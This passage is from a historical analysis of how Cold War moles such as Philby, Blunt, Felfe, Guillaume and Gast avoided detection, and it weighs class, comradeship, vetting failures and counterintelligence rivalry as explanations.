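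Cuba's reputation is now also part of a political dispute. In a July 2026 report, the State Department accused Cuban spies of reaching the highest levels of government. The report contained little new information, according to AFP's *US accuses Cuba of sweeping spy campaign, aiding American left* (2026), and critics quoted by The Intercept (2026) called it a weapon in the Trump administration's campaign for intervention in Cuba.

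A strong work record brought Montes and Rocha wider access and probably made suspicions about them harder to believe. But moles could avoid detection without one. Myers thought his supervisor distrusted him, and Hanssen went undetected for 21 years despite being a poor manager.

Early loyalty to a foreign government may help a mole avoid detection because colleagues see no sudden change in behaviour. It also lengthens the measured time to detection because the count starts earlier. Rocha had been a Cuban agent for eight years before he joined the State Department, and Myers for about six before he had a top-secret clearance. They had few or no secrets to misuse in those years, so no employer could have caught them doing it.

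### Whether ideological spies last longer than paid ones

The three Cuban agents, Montes, Myers and Rocha, had an average latency of 32 years. Five other American moles discussed so far, Ames, Hanssen, Walker, Lipka and Chin, spied for pay and averaged 22. The difference may be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to choose three spies from these eight, 12 give an average at least as high as that of the Cuban agents, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Montes and Myers alone average 23.5 years, hardly more than the paid spies. The sample also includes only famous cases and leaves out ideological spies who failed quickly.

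The larger databases do not show whether spies with one motive last longer than spies with another. Herbig found that money was a motive for 41 percent of the Americans who began spying before 1980, 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 28 percent of those who began later. In the latest group, 22 percent, or about 15 people, acted from divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause. These percentages measure only how common each motive was, and the latest group's three ten-year cases are too few to divide by motive.

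Whether spies were paid is also a poor indicator of whether they acted out of belief. In the same group, 68 percent received no money, but some of those unpaid spies had tried to sell secrets and failed. Chin took money for decades but said he had wanted to improve relations between China and the United States.

Even with a much larger sample, researchers would have to separate the effect of a spy's motive from the effect of how the spy was recruited and handled. Many people who spied for money approached a foreign embassy on their own, and the FBI caught some of them the first time they tried. Cuba sought out Montes, Myers and Rocha and handled them patiently for years. A paid spy with the same training and support might have lasted just as long.

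## The Cambridge spies and the question of class

Like Cuba's agents, the Cambridge spies chose their side before they had access to secrets. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross in the 1930s, and all five later worked in British ministries or intelligence services. The popular explanation for their long careers, however, is class rather than belief. It holds that the men who ran those institutions could not imagine treason by people from their own schools and universities, and covered it up when they found it.

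In January 2025 the National Archives opened more than 100 files from MI5, including 22 on Blunt, 22 on Cairncross and 21 on Philby. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes transcripts of interrogations and bugged telephone calls, along with surveillance reports and letters. The files are good evidence of what MI5 knew and when, but are less useful on MI6, the foreign intelligence service that employed Philby, because MI6 keeps its own files closed. Much of what historians know about how Philby's MI6 colleagues treated him comes from memoirs and interviews.

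### Five careers

Maclean joined the Foreign Office in 1935 and served in Paris, Washington and Cairo. Philby joined MI6 in 1940 and went to Washington in 1949. Burgess worked for the BBC, a wartime propaganda department and the Foreign Office. Blunt spent five years in MI5, then went back to art history and looked after the royal picture collection. Cairncross worked in several ministries and at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In 1941 alone, Maclean supplied Moscow with 4,419 documents and Cairncross supplied 3,449, according to The New York Review of Books.

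Some of the dates below come from official statements and released files. The rest are the ones usually given in histories.

| | Recruited | First secret work | First serious suspicion | End of regular access | Flight or confession | Public exposure as a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philby | 1934 | 1940 | 1951 | 1951 | January 1963 | July 1963 |
| Maclean | 1934 | 1935 | April 1951 | May 1951 | May 1951 | September 1955 |
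| Burgess | 1934 | 1939 | May 1951 | May 1951 | May 1951 | September 1955 |
| Blunt | 1937 | 1940 | 1951 | 1945 | April 1964 | November 1979 |
| Cairncross | 1936 | 1936 | 1951 | 1952 | February 1964 | 1990 |

The five cases are closer to one test of British counterintelligence than to five, because a single investigation brought all five men under suspicion in 1951. Decrypted Soviet cables led MI5 to Maclean in April, and he and Burgess fled on 25 May. Philby came under suspicion because Burgess had been his friend and lodger. Someone told MI5 that in 1937 Burgess had named Blunt as one of his sources, and investigators found notes by Cairncross among Burgess's papers.

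The Cambridge spies took a combined total of about 118 years to detect, counting each man's time until he fled or confessed. For roughly 80 of those years, all before 1951, nobody seriously suspected them. During the other 38, MI5 suspected Philby, Blunt and Cairncross but could not or did not expose them.

### How class might have protected them

Before the war, the diplomatic service saw no need for security checks on its own members. Robert Cecil, who later worked with Maclean, compared it to a well-ordered family, with "areas into which one did not pry" (quoted in Lomas and Murphy, *The Foreign Office 'Thought Police'*, 2023). MI6 relied on personal recommendation. Its deputy head, Valentine Vivian, vouched for Philby after Philby's father assured him that his son's communism had been youthful silliness (Dublin Review of Books).

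By 1945 the Foreign Office was checking new recruits against MI5's records, a procedure called negative vetting. It could identify only people MI5 had already noticed, and it found nothing against Maclean or Burgess. By 1951 the office had screened fewer than half of its senior posts. Positive vetting, in which investigators look into a person's background and question people who know them, began in 1952.

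The Foreign Office also tolerated behaviour that should have worried it. In Cairo, Maclean broke a colleague's leg in one drunken incident and smashed up a flat used by American embassy staff in another. The British embassy sent him home in 1950, and the Foreign Office blamed his behaviour on drink and overwork. Its own Security Department began to learn the details only ten months later. By then Maclean was running the American Department, a post he was given after five months of medical treatment.

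Burgess gave away secrets on a trip to Gibraltar and Tangier in 1949. George Carey-Foster, the head of the Security Department, asked MI5 about prosecuting him. Guy Liddell, MI5's deputy head and a friend of Burgess, replied that Burgess was not the sort to pass secrets deliberately. Burgess was reprimanded and posted to Washington. The diplomat Gladwyn Jebb had long thought him unfit for the service but had never reported it. He explained afterwards that "to say nothing is often the line of least resistance".

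Philby's colleagues stood by him even after he came under suspicion. In December 1951 the barrister Helenus Milmo questioned him for MI5. Philby often had no answer, but he admitted nothing. According to the usual account, many MI6 officers thought MI5 was persecuting an innocent man. In November 1955 the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country (Hansard, 1955). Philby then moved to Beirut as a journalist and did more work for MI6. When proof emerged, MI6 sent his old friend Nicholas Elliott to confront him. On 11 January 1963 Philby made a partial confession, in which he admitted betraying the would-be defector Konstantin Volkov. He fled to the Soviet Union later that month.

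These episodes show that colleagues trusted the spies, but not that people from humbler backgrounds were trusted less. The 1955 debate provides some evidence of that. A Labour member complained that the Ministry of Supply had screened manual workers on the slightest suspicion, while the Foreign Office went easier on its own staff. Herbert Morrison, who had run the ministry for a few months in 1940, agreed there was some truth in this. He had looked into the dismissal of some workmen and found the grounds inadequate. Also in 1940, MI5 hired Blunt, although he was known to have held Marxist views at Cambridge.

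### The case against the class explanation

The historian Richard Davenport-Hines makes the fullest attack on the class explanation in *Enemies Within* (2018). He argues that Moscow's agents in British government came from a mixture of classes, and that historians who blame an upper-class establishment are repeating the spies' own Marxist view of Britain. He places the Cambridge spies in a "mezzanine class", below the aristocracy.

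Davenport-Hines is right that the spies were not aristocrats, but this refutes only the crudest version of the argument that class protected them. Burgess had been to Eton, Philby to Westminster and Blunt to Marlborough, all expensive private schools. Davenport-Hines quotes a British ambassador who said that privileged Englishmen asked where a young man had been to school, not who his father was. A shared education could have won the spies trust even without a title in the family.

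Cairncross is a better counterexample. He came from a lower-middle-class Scottish family, and Burgess wrote that "one cannot call him a gentleman." Yet he kept his access to secrets for about 16 years, as long as Maclean and longer than Philby or Blunt. He and Maclean both entered the Foreign Office by competitive examination, so neither needed a friend to get him in.

Poor security is another explanation. Before the war, one official, known as Mr Cheeseman, looked after the codes, locks and keys of every British embassy and consulate. The Foreign Office founded its Security Department only in 1946, and by 1951 it had six staff. Staff who weren't well-born also resisted its rules. Lomas and Murphy cite a security officer at the Washington embassy who found most senior diplomats helpful and met more opposition from clerical and administrative staff.

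Many people of all classes also regarded student communism as a phase. Macmillan asked Parliament whether it would have barred a man from public service in the 1930s for communist sympathies at university, and members called out "No". Morrison, who had attended only elementary schools, took the same view. He recalled that students at Oxford had voted not to fight for king and country, but that most of them fought when war came.

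The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union is a weak excuse for hiring Philby and Blunt, because it began in June 1941, after both had joined. When MI5 hired Blunt, the Soviet Union still had a pact with Germany. Haste is a more plausible reason. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister who named Blunt as a spy in 1979, suggested in her speech to Parliament, *Mr Anthony Blunt*, that MI5 might have relaxed its standards because it was expanding quickly to fight Hitler.

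Davenport-Hines thinks loyalty between men mattered more than class, since British ministries kept women out of senior posts. This is hard to test because nearly everyone with comparable access was a man. The Spectator's *The Cambridge spy ring and the myth of an upper-class cover up* (2018) praises the book but finds him sometimes too dismissive of class loyalty. Mark Pack's review for the website Spybrary, also titled *Enemies Within*, accepts his account of the spies' middle-class origins but is less persuaded by his attempts to explain away the services' amateurism. Both objections seem fair. Liddell's defence of Burgess was amateurish whether it came from class loyalty, male loyalty or friendship.

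### Why suspicion did not lead to exposure

In 1951 the government had a practical reason not to arrest Maclean. Its evidence was circumstantial and came from a secret source, so a prosecution would probably have required a confession. MI5 watched him in London but not at his country home, where he was more likely to notice the surveillance, and he escaped. MI5 had taken the same risk with Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who gave the Soviets atomic secrets, but Fuchs confessed.

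Blunt's case lasted much longer. He denied everything in 11 interviews. Early in 1964 MI5 received new information from an American Blunt had recruited, but could not use it in court. The attorney general, Sir John Hobson, then authorized an offer of immunity from prosecution in return for a confession. On 23 April the MI5 officer Arthur Martin visited Blunt at his flat and promised that no action would follow if he told the truth. Blunt asked for five minutes to "wrestle with my conscience", poured himself a drink and confessed. Martin suspected Blunt was still holding something back.

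Blunt's immunity is easier to defend than the secrecy that followed. MI5 had no case it could take to court and wanted to learn about other spies. It also didn't want Blunt's former Soviet controllers to know he was talking, which was a reason to leave him in his unpaid royal post. These arguments grew weaker as his information aged, yet the government kept the secret for 15 years. The South China Morning Post attributes the immunity itself to a wish to avoid admitting there was another spy. Embarrassment was probably a stronger motive in the 1970s, when the government would have had to explain why a confessed Soviet agent was still advising the Queen on her pictures.

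Few people knew about Blunt. In 1964 the home secretary, Henry Brooke, decided not to tell the prime minister, according to files described by The Herald. Prime ministers knew from 1967 onwards. Officials told the Queen's private secretary before Blunt confessed, but the newly opened files record no conversation with the Queen herself until 1973. When Thatcher explained the immunity to Parliament, one member called out that there was "one law for them and another law for everybody else".

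Cairncross's case suggests otherwise. He confessed in Ohio in February 1964, outside the reach of British police, and the government never prosecuted him either. A newspaper reported his admission in 1979, but the public did not learn that he was the fifth member of the group until 1990. Melita Norwood, the secretary who passed on atomic research, also escaped prosecution, although she had none of Blunt's connections.

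Some of the delay was due to a mistake. Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorized history with extensive access to its archives, called the slow discovery of the five its worst failure of the Cold War. In RFE/RL's *Cambridge Historian Writes Definitive History Of Britain's MI5* (2009), he explained that the defector Anatoly Golitsyn had told MI5 the five were all at Cambridge at the same time. They were not, and the error led MI5 to keep looking for members of the group after it had found them all. MI5 realized in the early 1980s that it had solved the case in 1964.

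### Spies from other backgrounds

If class was the main reason the Cambridge spies lasted, British spies without their advantages should have come under suspicion much sooner. These six provide a rough comparison. Most of the dates are the ones histories usually give.

| Spy | Position | Began spying | Discovery or serious suspicion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Oldham | Foreign Office cipher clerk | 1929 | 1940, after his death | 11 |
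| John King | Foreign Office cipher clerk | 1935 | 1939 | 4 |
| Melita Norwood | Secretary at a metals research association | 1937 | 1965 | 28 |
| George Blake | MI6 officer | 1951 | 1961 | 10 |
| John Vassall | Admiralty clerk | 1955 | 1962 | 7 |
| Geoffrey Prime | Linguist at GCHQ, the codebreaking agency | 1968 | 1982 | 14 |

The six spies in the comparison group lasted just over 12 years on average. The Cambridge spies went about 16 years from recruitment to serious suspicion, but Soviet intelligence recruited most of them before they had any secrets to pass on. Their average is 13 years when counted from their first secret work. The difference of less than a year isn't meaningful, because the groups are too small and the six were too obviously hand-picked. Without Norwood, the average for the other five falls to about nine years. The comparison is therefore consistent with a modest class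 advantage but gives little support for a large one.

Blake is the most useful of the six to compare with Philby because both worked for MI6. He was born in Rotterdam to a Dutch mother and a father from Constantinople who had British nationality. MI6 recruited him during the war, and he offered his services to the Soviets while a prisoner in Korea. He spied for ten years before a Polish defector gave him away, while Philby had been in MI6 for 11 years when he came under suspicion. Blake had no old school friends in the service to explain his survival. Davenport-Hines thinks the records needed to judge Blake reliably are still unavailable, so later releases could change this picture.

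Britain treated Blake and Philby very differently after discovering them. A court sentenced Blake to 42 years in prison in 1961. Less than two years later, according to most accounts, Elliott offered Philby immunity. Class may have played a part, but the cases also differed in other ways. Blake was still a serving officer and confessed in London without a promise of immunity. Philby had lost his regular access in 1951 and was in Beirut, where Britain could not easily arrest him.

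American cases also count against a mainly British explanation. In 1939 Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet courier, gave a senior State Department official a list of names that included the diplomat Alger Hiss. Hiss stayed at the department until 1946. He was a Harvard-trained lawyer with influential friends, so his case doesn't rule out social privilege as an explanation. Robert Hanssen, a Chicago policeman's son, and Larry Chin, an immigrant translator, are clearer counterexamples. They went undetected for 21 and 33 years, respectively. Their employers trusted insiders too much, even those without elite social ties.

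### How much of the delay class explains

Class bias may have slowed the search that led to Maclean. The search began in January 1949, when MI5 learned that British secrets had reached Moscow a few years earlier, and took two years and three months. When MI5 told Carey-Foster that a traitor might be at work, he found it "inconceivable" that any senior member of the Foreign Office could be one. Investigators were readier to look at secretaries and cipher clerks. That was partly prejudice, but the only Soviet spies the Foreign Office had previously found among its British staff, Oldham and King, were both cipher clerks. Investigators also started with about 6,000 possible suspects and very little information.

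Even if class bias caused the entire delay, it accounts for only a little over two of Maclean's 17 years. His exposure led MI5 to the others, so catching him in early 1949 might have brought suspicion on all five at once and cut about 11 years from their combined 80 before 1951. A prompt report of Maclean's behaviour in Cairo would have cut a year at most, since no one had complained about his conduct in his first 14 years of service. Firmer discipline might have removed Burgess by 1948 or 1949, but probably for indiscretion, without revealing that he was a spy.

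The effect of class on hiring could be larger, but nobody can measure it. Serious background checks might have kept out Philby, Burgess and Blunt, but employers did not run them on applicants of any class. Such checks would not necessarily have excluded former student communists either. In the first few years of positive vetting, the Foreign Office examined about 900 cases and found four people who left because of their politics.

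Personal loyalty probably made the most difference to Philby after 1951. His friends in MI6 helped him back into intelligence work and may have delayed his exposure by several years. Much of the delay would have happened anyway, because MI5, though convinced of his guilt, had no usable evidence until 1962.

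## Felfe, Guillaume and the penetration of West Germany

Heinz Felfe, like Philby, had old colleagues who stood by him. They had served with him in the SS, Nazi Germany's elite guard, or in the SD, its intelligence service, and they helped him into West German intelligence, where he spied for the KGB for ten years. Günter Guillaume, who had no such friends, came from East Germany in 1956 as an apparent refugee, and by 1970 he was working in the chancellor's office.

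Much of the evidence on Felfe comes from American files. *CIA Files Relating to Heinz Felfe, SS officer and KGB Spy*, by the historian Norman Goda, describes the records that the CIA released about 45 years after Felfe's arrest. They include *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe* (1969), a CIA study that used the case to show how the KGB supports a mole. The study draws on fairly frank statements from two of Felfe's accomplices, but Felfe himself never admitted more than investigators could prove. It also tends to treat events that helped him as part of a KGB plan, and parts of it are guesses.

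### How former SS men brought Felfe in

Reinhard Gehlen, a former general, rebuilt his wartime intelligence staff under American supervision as the Gehlen Organization, which hired Felfe. In 1956 it became the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. In its early years, the organization did not check the backgrounds of new staff or routinely ask other agencies about them. Instead, it tried to limit what a traitor could learn by keeping its sections apart.

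Felfe came from Dresden, as did his friend Hans Clemens, a former SD officer. Clemens's wife still lived there and worked for the KGB. In February 1950 she took Clemens to a KGB colonel known as Max, who showed him the bombed city and offered him a chance of revenge on the Americans. Clemens agreed, partly for money, and gave Max a list of possible recruits that included Felfe. In June Clemens joined the Gehlen Organization with the help of Wilhelm Krichbaum, an acquaintance from the Dresden police. He later recommended Felfe to Krichbaum, who arranged a job for Felfe too. Felfe visited Max in September 1951 and started work at the Gehlen Organization that November.

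Krichbaum may have been a Soviet agent. *RG 263 Detailed Report, Wilhelm Krichbaum*, which reviews the CIA's file on him, concludes that he was working for the KGB as early as 1950. The CIA's own study treats this as a strong suspicion that nobody could prove. Felfe could have been hired even if Krichbaum wasn't an agent, since a former policeman might well have helped two old acquaintances without instructions from Moscow.

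### How the KGB built Felfe's reputation

Felfe moved to headquarters in August 1953 and a few months later took over a case code-named LENA. The agent was Günther Hofe, an East German publisher and politician who was already supplying the Gehlen Organization with political reports. In early 1954 Hofe said that the KGB had recruited him to build a spy network in Bonn, the West German capital. Felfe's employers thought they now had a double agent inside a Soviet operation. According to the CIA, the KGB had almost certainly controlled Hofe from the start.

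Hofe's reports were often excellent. He identified real East German and Soviet military intelligence agents, whom the KGB was willing to lose, and supplied accurate telephone numbers and car registrations from the KGB's headquarters in East Berlin. His network in Bonn recruited only one real source, an ailing press officer who collected wastepaper. This made the KGB look incompetent, while Felfe gained a reputation as an expert on it.

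The case also gave Felfe access to secrets outside his own service. A double agent needs some genuine information to hand over, or the other side will stop trusting him. Felfe persuaded the federal attorney general to rule that anything the other side already knew was no longer secret. After that, if a KGB officer told Hofe that the KGB had a subject covered, Felfe could argue for releasing information about it. If officials refused, he had still learned what they wanted to protect and could pass it on secretly.

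Hofe could also report that the KGB was interested in a particular West German official. This gave Felfe a reason to investigate the official for weaknesses that the KGB might exploit. Felfe sent the results to the KGB, and Hofe later reported that the KGB had lost interest.

According to the CIA's study, Felfe spent six years as deputy chief of the section that worked against Soviet espionage and was the effective head of its Soviet work. Goda says Felfe took charge of that work in 1955. Gehlen trusted him enough to have him give personal briefings on sensitive cases. The CIA later estimated that Felfe had betrayed or endangered about 15,000 items of information.

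### Warnings about Felfe

Felfe had worked for British intelligence before joining the Gehlen Organization. The British dropped him in April 1950 because he had tried to sell information to other buyers and would not give up his SS friends. Their files also contained his offer to run Clemens as a double agent against the Soviets, a sign that Clemens might already be in touch with them. In January 1958 the BND received only a general summary that left out the offer.

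Ludwig Albert, a senior officer at one of Gehlen's field bases, repeatedly accused Felfe, and in 1954 and 1955 he told the US Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps that Felfe was probably a Soviet agent. But he made similar complaints about other colleagues who had moved to headquarters, and his base had a long rivalry with the headquarters section that employed Felfe. Then an East German agent named Albert as a spy. Police arrested him in 1955, and he was found hanged in his cell that July. Evidence from his home convinced Gehlen's security staff that he had worked for the KGB. The CIA suspected that the KGB had sacrificed him to protect Felfe, though it had no proof.

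Albert's arrest made his accusations easier to dismiss, even though they were correct. Gehlen's staff still opened a security review of Felfe. In February 1956 they asked him, "officer to officer", whether he had belonged to the SD, and he said no. Nobody checked the wartime personnel records in Berlin, which would have exposed the lie.

A KGB officer who defected in 1954 provided the cover names of two agents in the organization, "Peter" and "Paul". They were Clemens and Felfe, but he knew too little to identify them. In 1957 a CIA security officer reasoned that the KGB would have deliberately exposed so many of its agents in Gehlen's field offices only if it had others left. He suggested several suspects, including Felfe and Clemens, but the BND did not act.

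That analysis deserved a proper investigation. Felfe's lie about the SD was weaker evidence, because many of his colleagues had similar pasts. According to the CIA's study, almost any investigation of BND staff at the time would have found damaging information, and possible Soviet connections, for a number of them.

### What exposed Felfe

In March 1959 Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer secretly working for the CIA, reported that the KGB had two agents in a BND group that had visited the United States in 1956. Felfe was one of six BND officers on that trip. The CIA tapped his telephone in Munich and followed him on some of his travels, but it did not tell the BND for nearly two years because a leak could have exposed Goleniewski. It told Gehlen in February 1961, after Goleniewski had escaped to the West.

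The BND then tapped the telephone at Felfe's weekend house. Clemens complained there about the cost of his calls, which would not have mattered if they had been official. Investigators learned that he was receiving coded radio messages and passing them to Felfe. But as late as 19 October 1961, the federal attorney's office advised that none of the recordings would stand up in court. On 4 November Clemens received another message and said he would send it to Felfe by registered post. Investigators intercepted the letter and arrested both men two days later. Felfe had a list of questions from the KGB in his wallet.

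About 23 of the 32 months between Goleniewski's report and Felfe's arrest were spent protecting the source, and the other nine were spent gathering evidence with the BND's help. Felfe's friendship with Clemens also contributed to his downfall. In 1958 the KGB told the two men to communicate through hiding places and a Soviet officer living under a false identity in West Germany, but they refused and kept telephoning each other.

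### Guillaume's vetting

Guillaume and his wife, Christel, moved to Frankfurt in May 1956. They went straight to the flat of Christel's mother, a Dutch citizen, and so avoided the refugee reception camps. Guillaume helped run a coffee shop, then worked his way up in the local Social Democratic Party. In 1969 he managed the constituency campaign of Georg Leber, a government minister. When the party's leader, Willy Brandt, became chancellor that autumn, a senior official in the Chancellery who knew Guillaume suggested him for a job dealing with trade unions and employers.

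In 1974 a government commission reconstructed Guillaume's vetting in the Bundestag's *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*. The Chancellery sent its first inquiries in early December 1969, and two warnings came back within nine days. The West Berlin police had a 1955 report that a photographer named Guillaume, who worked for the East Berlin publisher Volk und Wissen, was a suspected agent. The BND had an April 1954 note that he had travelled to West Germany for the same publisher to make contacts and infiltrate other firms.

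The BND's president said the agency's source was reliable. He advised the Chancellery to question Guillaume, investigate his life after 1954 and consider giving him a job elsewhere. Egon Bahr, a senior Chancellery official, wrote that some risk would remain even if Guillaume made a good impression.

On 7 January 1970 Horst Ehmke, the head of the Chancellery, told Guillaume about the suspicions and asked for an explanation. Guillaume calmly denied having been a spy, and five days later he supplied a written account of his career. Ehmke passed the matter to the BfV, the domestic intelligence service. It interviewed four references Guillaume had named, all of whom knew him only from Frankfurt. On 26 January it declared the check complete without waiting for several replies. The next day a BfV official offered to look for refugees who had worked at the publisher. According to his note of the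 meeting, the Chancellery asked him to hold off, though the Chancellery official disputed this. Guillaume started work on 28 January.

The commission also found evidence that never reached the people making the decision. The BND had three more index cards about Guillaume, but they came from a closed branch office whose cards it had not yet merged with its main files. The original informant had said in 1955 that Guillaume often missed work without explanation, that Communist Party officials had told his supervisor not to ask why, and that he had apparently left the publisher to work full time against the West. By 1969 the police had shortened this to a suspicion that he was an agent. The BfV asked its department for left-wing radicalism about Volk und Wissen, but not its counterespionage department, which had relevant information.

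Guillaume had also given three different accounts of when he worked for the publisher. A Chancellery official compared his forms but decided they agreed.

None of this would have convicted him. Many refugees had done political errands in East Germany, and the group that passed on the 1955 warning had not thought it very important. But the Chancellery did not need proof to give a sensitive job to someone else. Investigators later established that the two warnings came from different sources, which made them much stronger together. The Chancellery had asked the BND in December 1969 whether its information was independent, and the BND did nothing to find out.

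### Watching Guillaume beside Brandt

According to the usual accounts, a BfV officer noticed early in 1973 that Guillaume's name had come up in several separate spy cases. A colleague connected him with East German radio messages that West German codebreakers had read in the 1950s. One sent birthday greetings to an agent at the beginning of February, and another, from April 1957, congratulated an agent on a "second man". Guillaume's birthday was 1 February, and his son was born on 8 April 1957. The messages had been in the files when he was vetted, and his date of birth was on his forms, but nobody had compared them.

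In late May 1973 the head of the BfV told the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that the agency suspected Guillaume, and Genscher told Brandt. Guillaume had been one of the chancellor's personal aides since late 1972. The BfV wanted to leave him in place because the old messages would probably not be enough for a trial, and because it hoped to catch him meeting a courier. Brandt agreed to change nothing. That July he took Guillaume on holiday to Norway, where Guillaume handled incoming telex messages, including secret correspondence with President Nixon.

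Prosecutors opened a formal investigation of Guillaume on 7 March 1974, and police arrested him on 24 April. Eleven months of surveillance had produced little evidence against him, but he then announced that he was an East German officer. Brandt resigned on 6 May, taking responsibility for negligence in the affair.

The plan prolonged Guillaume's access because it depended on his noticing nothing. Taking papers away from him, or telling the colleagues who gave him them, might have warned him. About two-thirds of his time as a personal aide came after Brandt had been told. The BfV could have asked for a believable transfer to a less sensitive job, much as the FBI later moved Hanssen to a post where it could watch him, but a sudden move might also have led Guillaume to flee.

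The damage caused by the extra months is hard to assess. *Bericht und Antrag des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses* (Hirsch and Gerster, 1975) reports that the parliamentary inquiry decided not to examine which secrets Guillaume had seen, to avoid influencing his trial. Its members could not agree on the case, so the governing parties and the opposition wrote separate findings. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's HV A, later claimed that the Norway material never reached him because a courier who felt watched threw it into the Rhine. But Wolf had reason to play down an operation that had toppled a chancellor friendly to East Germany.

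Nine months of joint surveillance of Felfe produced the letter that helped convict him and led to the arrest of both his accomplices, but he too kept spying in the meantime. In September 1961 CIA officers followed him in Vienna, under orders to let him get away rather than be seen. He drove through a red light, lost them, and met his KGB handler about ten minutes later.

### Gabriele Gast and Rainer Rupp

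Gast and Rupp both grew up in West Germany. Most of what is known about them comes from their trials and from later interviews and memoirs. Gast was a politically conservative student when she visited East Germany in 1968 to research her doctorate. She fell in love with a man who turned out to work for the Stasi, and agreed to help. She joined the BND in 1973, became a senior analyst of the Soviet Union, and wrote reports that reached both the chancellor and the HV A.

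Rupp was a student in Mainz when the HV A recruited him in 1968. He joined NATO's headquarters in Brussels in 1977 and supplied documents on its plans and forces under the cover name "Topaz". His British wife helped him for some of that time.

Neither Gast nor Rupp was caught while the HV A was still operating. In 1990 one of its former officers told the West Germans about a woman in the BND, with enough personal detail to identify Gast. Police arrested her that September, days before reunification. Another former officer revealed that there had been a NATO source called "Topaz", but investigators identified him as Rupp only with the help of the HV A's microfilmed card indexes. They arrested him in July 1993.

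| Mole | Began working for the East | First job with access to state secrets | Arrest | Latency in years | Years from first access to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz Felfe | 1951 | 1951 | Nov 1961 | 10 | 10 |
| Günter Guillaume | 1956 | 1970 | Apr 1974 | 18 | 4 |
| Gabriele Gast | 1968 | 1973 | Sept 1990 | 22 | 17 |
| Rainer Rupp | 1968 | 1977 | July 1993 | 25 | 16 |

Two of these starting dates could be too late. The warnings about Guillaume suggest that he was already working for East Germany by 1954. Goleniewski thought the KGB had recruited Felfe while he was working for the British, which would add about three years to his latency.

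### Why West German moles lasted

Refugee cover helped Guillaume because millions of East Germans had made the same journey, and West German officials could not visit their former employers or neighbours. But officials could still check some of his past. An informant with inside knowledge of the publisher had warned about him in 1955, and the BfV thought it could trace refugees who had worked there. Felfe was not a refugee in this sense, and the Allies had his SS records. Gast and Rupp had ordinary West German backgrounds that any vetting officer could confirm.

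Felfe was hired because of wartime comradeship, which probably also made some of his colleagues reluctant to ask about his past. It doesn't explain the cases of Gast and Rupp, who were small children or not yet born when the war ended. Like class in Britain, comradeship helped some moles get in and kept their friends loyal to them, but moles without that advantage lasted at least as long.

Rivalry between services did the most harm in Felfe's case. Albert's feud with headquarters made his warnings look like spite, and the Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps never showed the CIA its records on Felfe. In Guillaume's case, rivalry mattered less than scattered files and hurried officials who did not ask for them.

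The HV A's patience and shared language better explain the cases of Guillaume, Gast and Rupp. Its officers could recruit West German students without an interpreter and wait years for them to reach useful jobs. As with Rocha, part of the time undetected came early. Guillaume spent the first 14 of his 18 years without a job that gave him access to state secrets. Gast and Rupp, however, had such access for 17 and 16 years. They had been recruited before they had secrets to betray, they had little in their pasts to alarm a vetting officer, and the HV A had sources in West German counterintelligence, such as Klaus Kuron, who could warn it of some investigations. They were exposed only when former HV A officers began to talk.

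## Moles inside counterintelligence units

Klaus Kuron could warn East Germany about investigations because he worked in the unit that ran them. In principle, counterintelligence is the safest place for a mole, since he may be the one who receives the evidence against him. Such moles have intercepted leads, followed the search for them, sold information about their unit's operations, and had chances to steer inquiries away from themselves. It is less clear that they go undetected longer than moles in other jobs.

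### Intercepting a lead: Philby and Konstantin Volkov

On 4 September 1945 Konstantin Volkov, the Soviet vice-consul in Istanbul, came to the British consulate with his wife, Zoya, and offered to defect. He said he was really the deputy head of Soviet intelligence in Turkey. He had already written to ask for a meeting but got no reply. Hale, in *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery*, says the British vice-consul lost the letter and forgot about it. But the intelligence-history blog Coldspur lists a note in the Foreign Office's file on the case that records a decision to ignore the letter.

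Volkov wanted asylum and £50,000. In return he offered the names of Soviet agents, and he described a few of them in writing as a sample. He wrote that there were nine in London, one of whom was acting as "the head of a Section of the British Counter-Espionage Service". He also warned that Moscow could read British cipher telegrams, so the consulate sent his papers to London by diplomatic bag. They reached Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, on about 19 September.

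Menzies gave the papers to Kim Philby, who ran the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence. Philby was the obvious officer to assess the offer, and he also fitted Volkov's description. According to Soviet sources cited by Hale, he soon had an urgent meeting with his Soviet controller. He also persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul. The Foreign Office gave him a letter dated 24 September for the British officials there, on which someone had written by hand, "we have every confidence in Philby".

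On 26 September the Soviets put Volkov and his wife, both heavily sedated, on a plane to Moscow, and later executed them. Philby reached Istanbul around the same time or up to two days later. He had colleagues telephone the Soviet consulate, but they learned nothing, and he suggested that Volkov had changed his mind. The British also had an innocent explanation for a leak, because one of their consular staff had mentioned Volkov's name on a telephone line that the Soviets might have tapped.

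Philby probably caused Volkov's death. He admitted betraying Volkov in his partial confession of 1963, and the timing also points to him, since the Soviets did nothing in the two weeks before he saw the papers and acted about a week after. But Volkov had also said that a Soviet agent worked in the British consulate, and Coldspur suggests that this person could have given him away. The question may not be settled soon, because the catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Konstantin Volkov, Vice-Consul, Soviet Embassy, Istanbul* lists a second file that the Foreign Office has kept closed.

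British mistakes gave Philby his chance. MI6 had an officer in Istanbul, Cyril Machray, who could have hidden Volkov and his wife, but the diplomats told him nothing until Philby arrived. Hale attributes this to rivalry between diplomats and spies. Menzies then took Volkov's claim about agents in London seriously but decided that checking everyone who might fit the description would be "impracticable as it would be invidious". Very few people ran a section of British counterespionage, so a check limited to them would have been manageable.

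Volkov never handed over his full list, so nobody knows whether it would have convicted Philby. If it had, Philby would have gone undetected for 11 years instead of 29. Philby kept his access to secrets for almost six more years.

### Watching the hunt: Robert Hanssen

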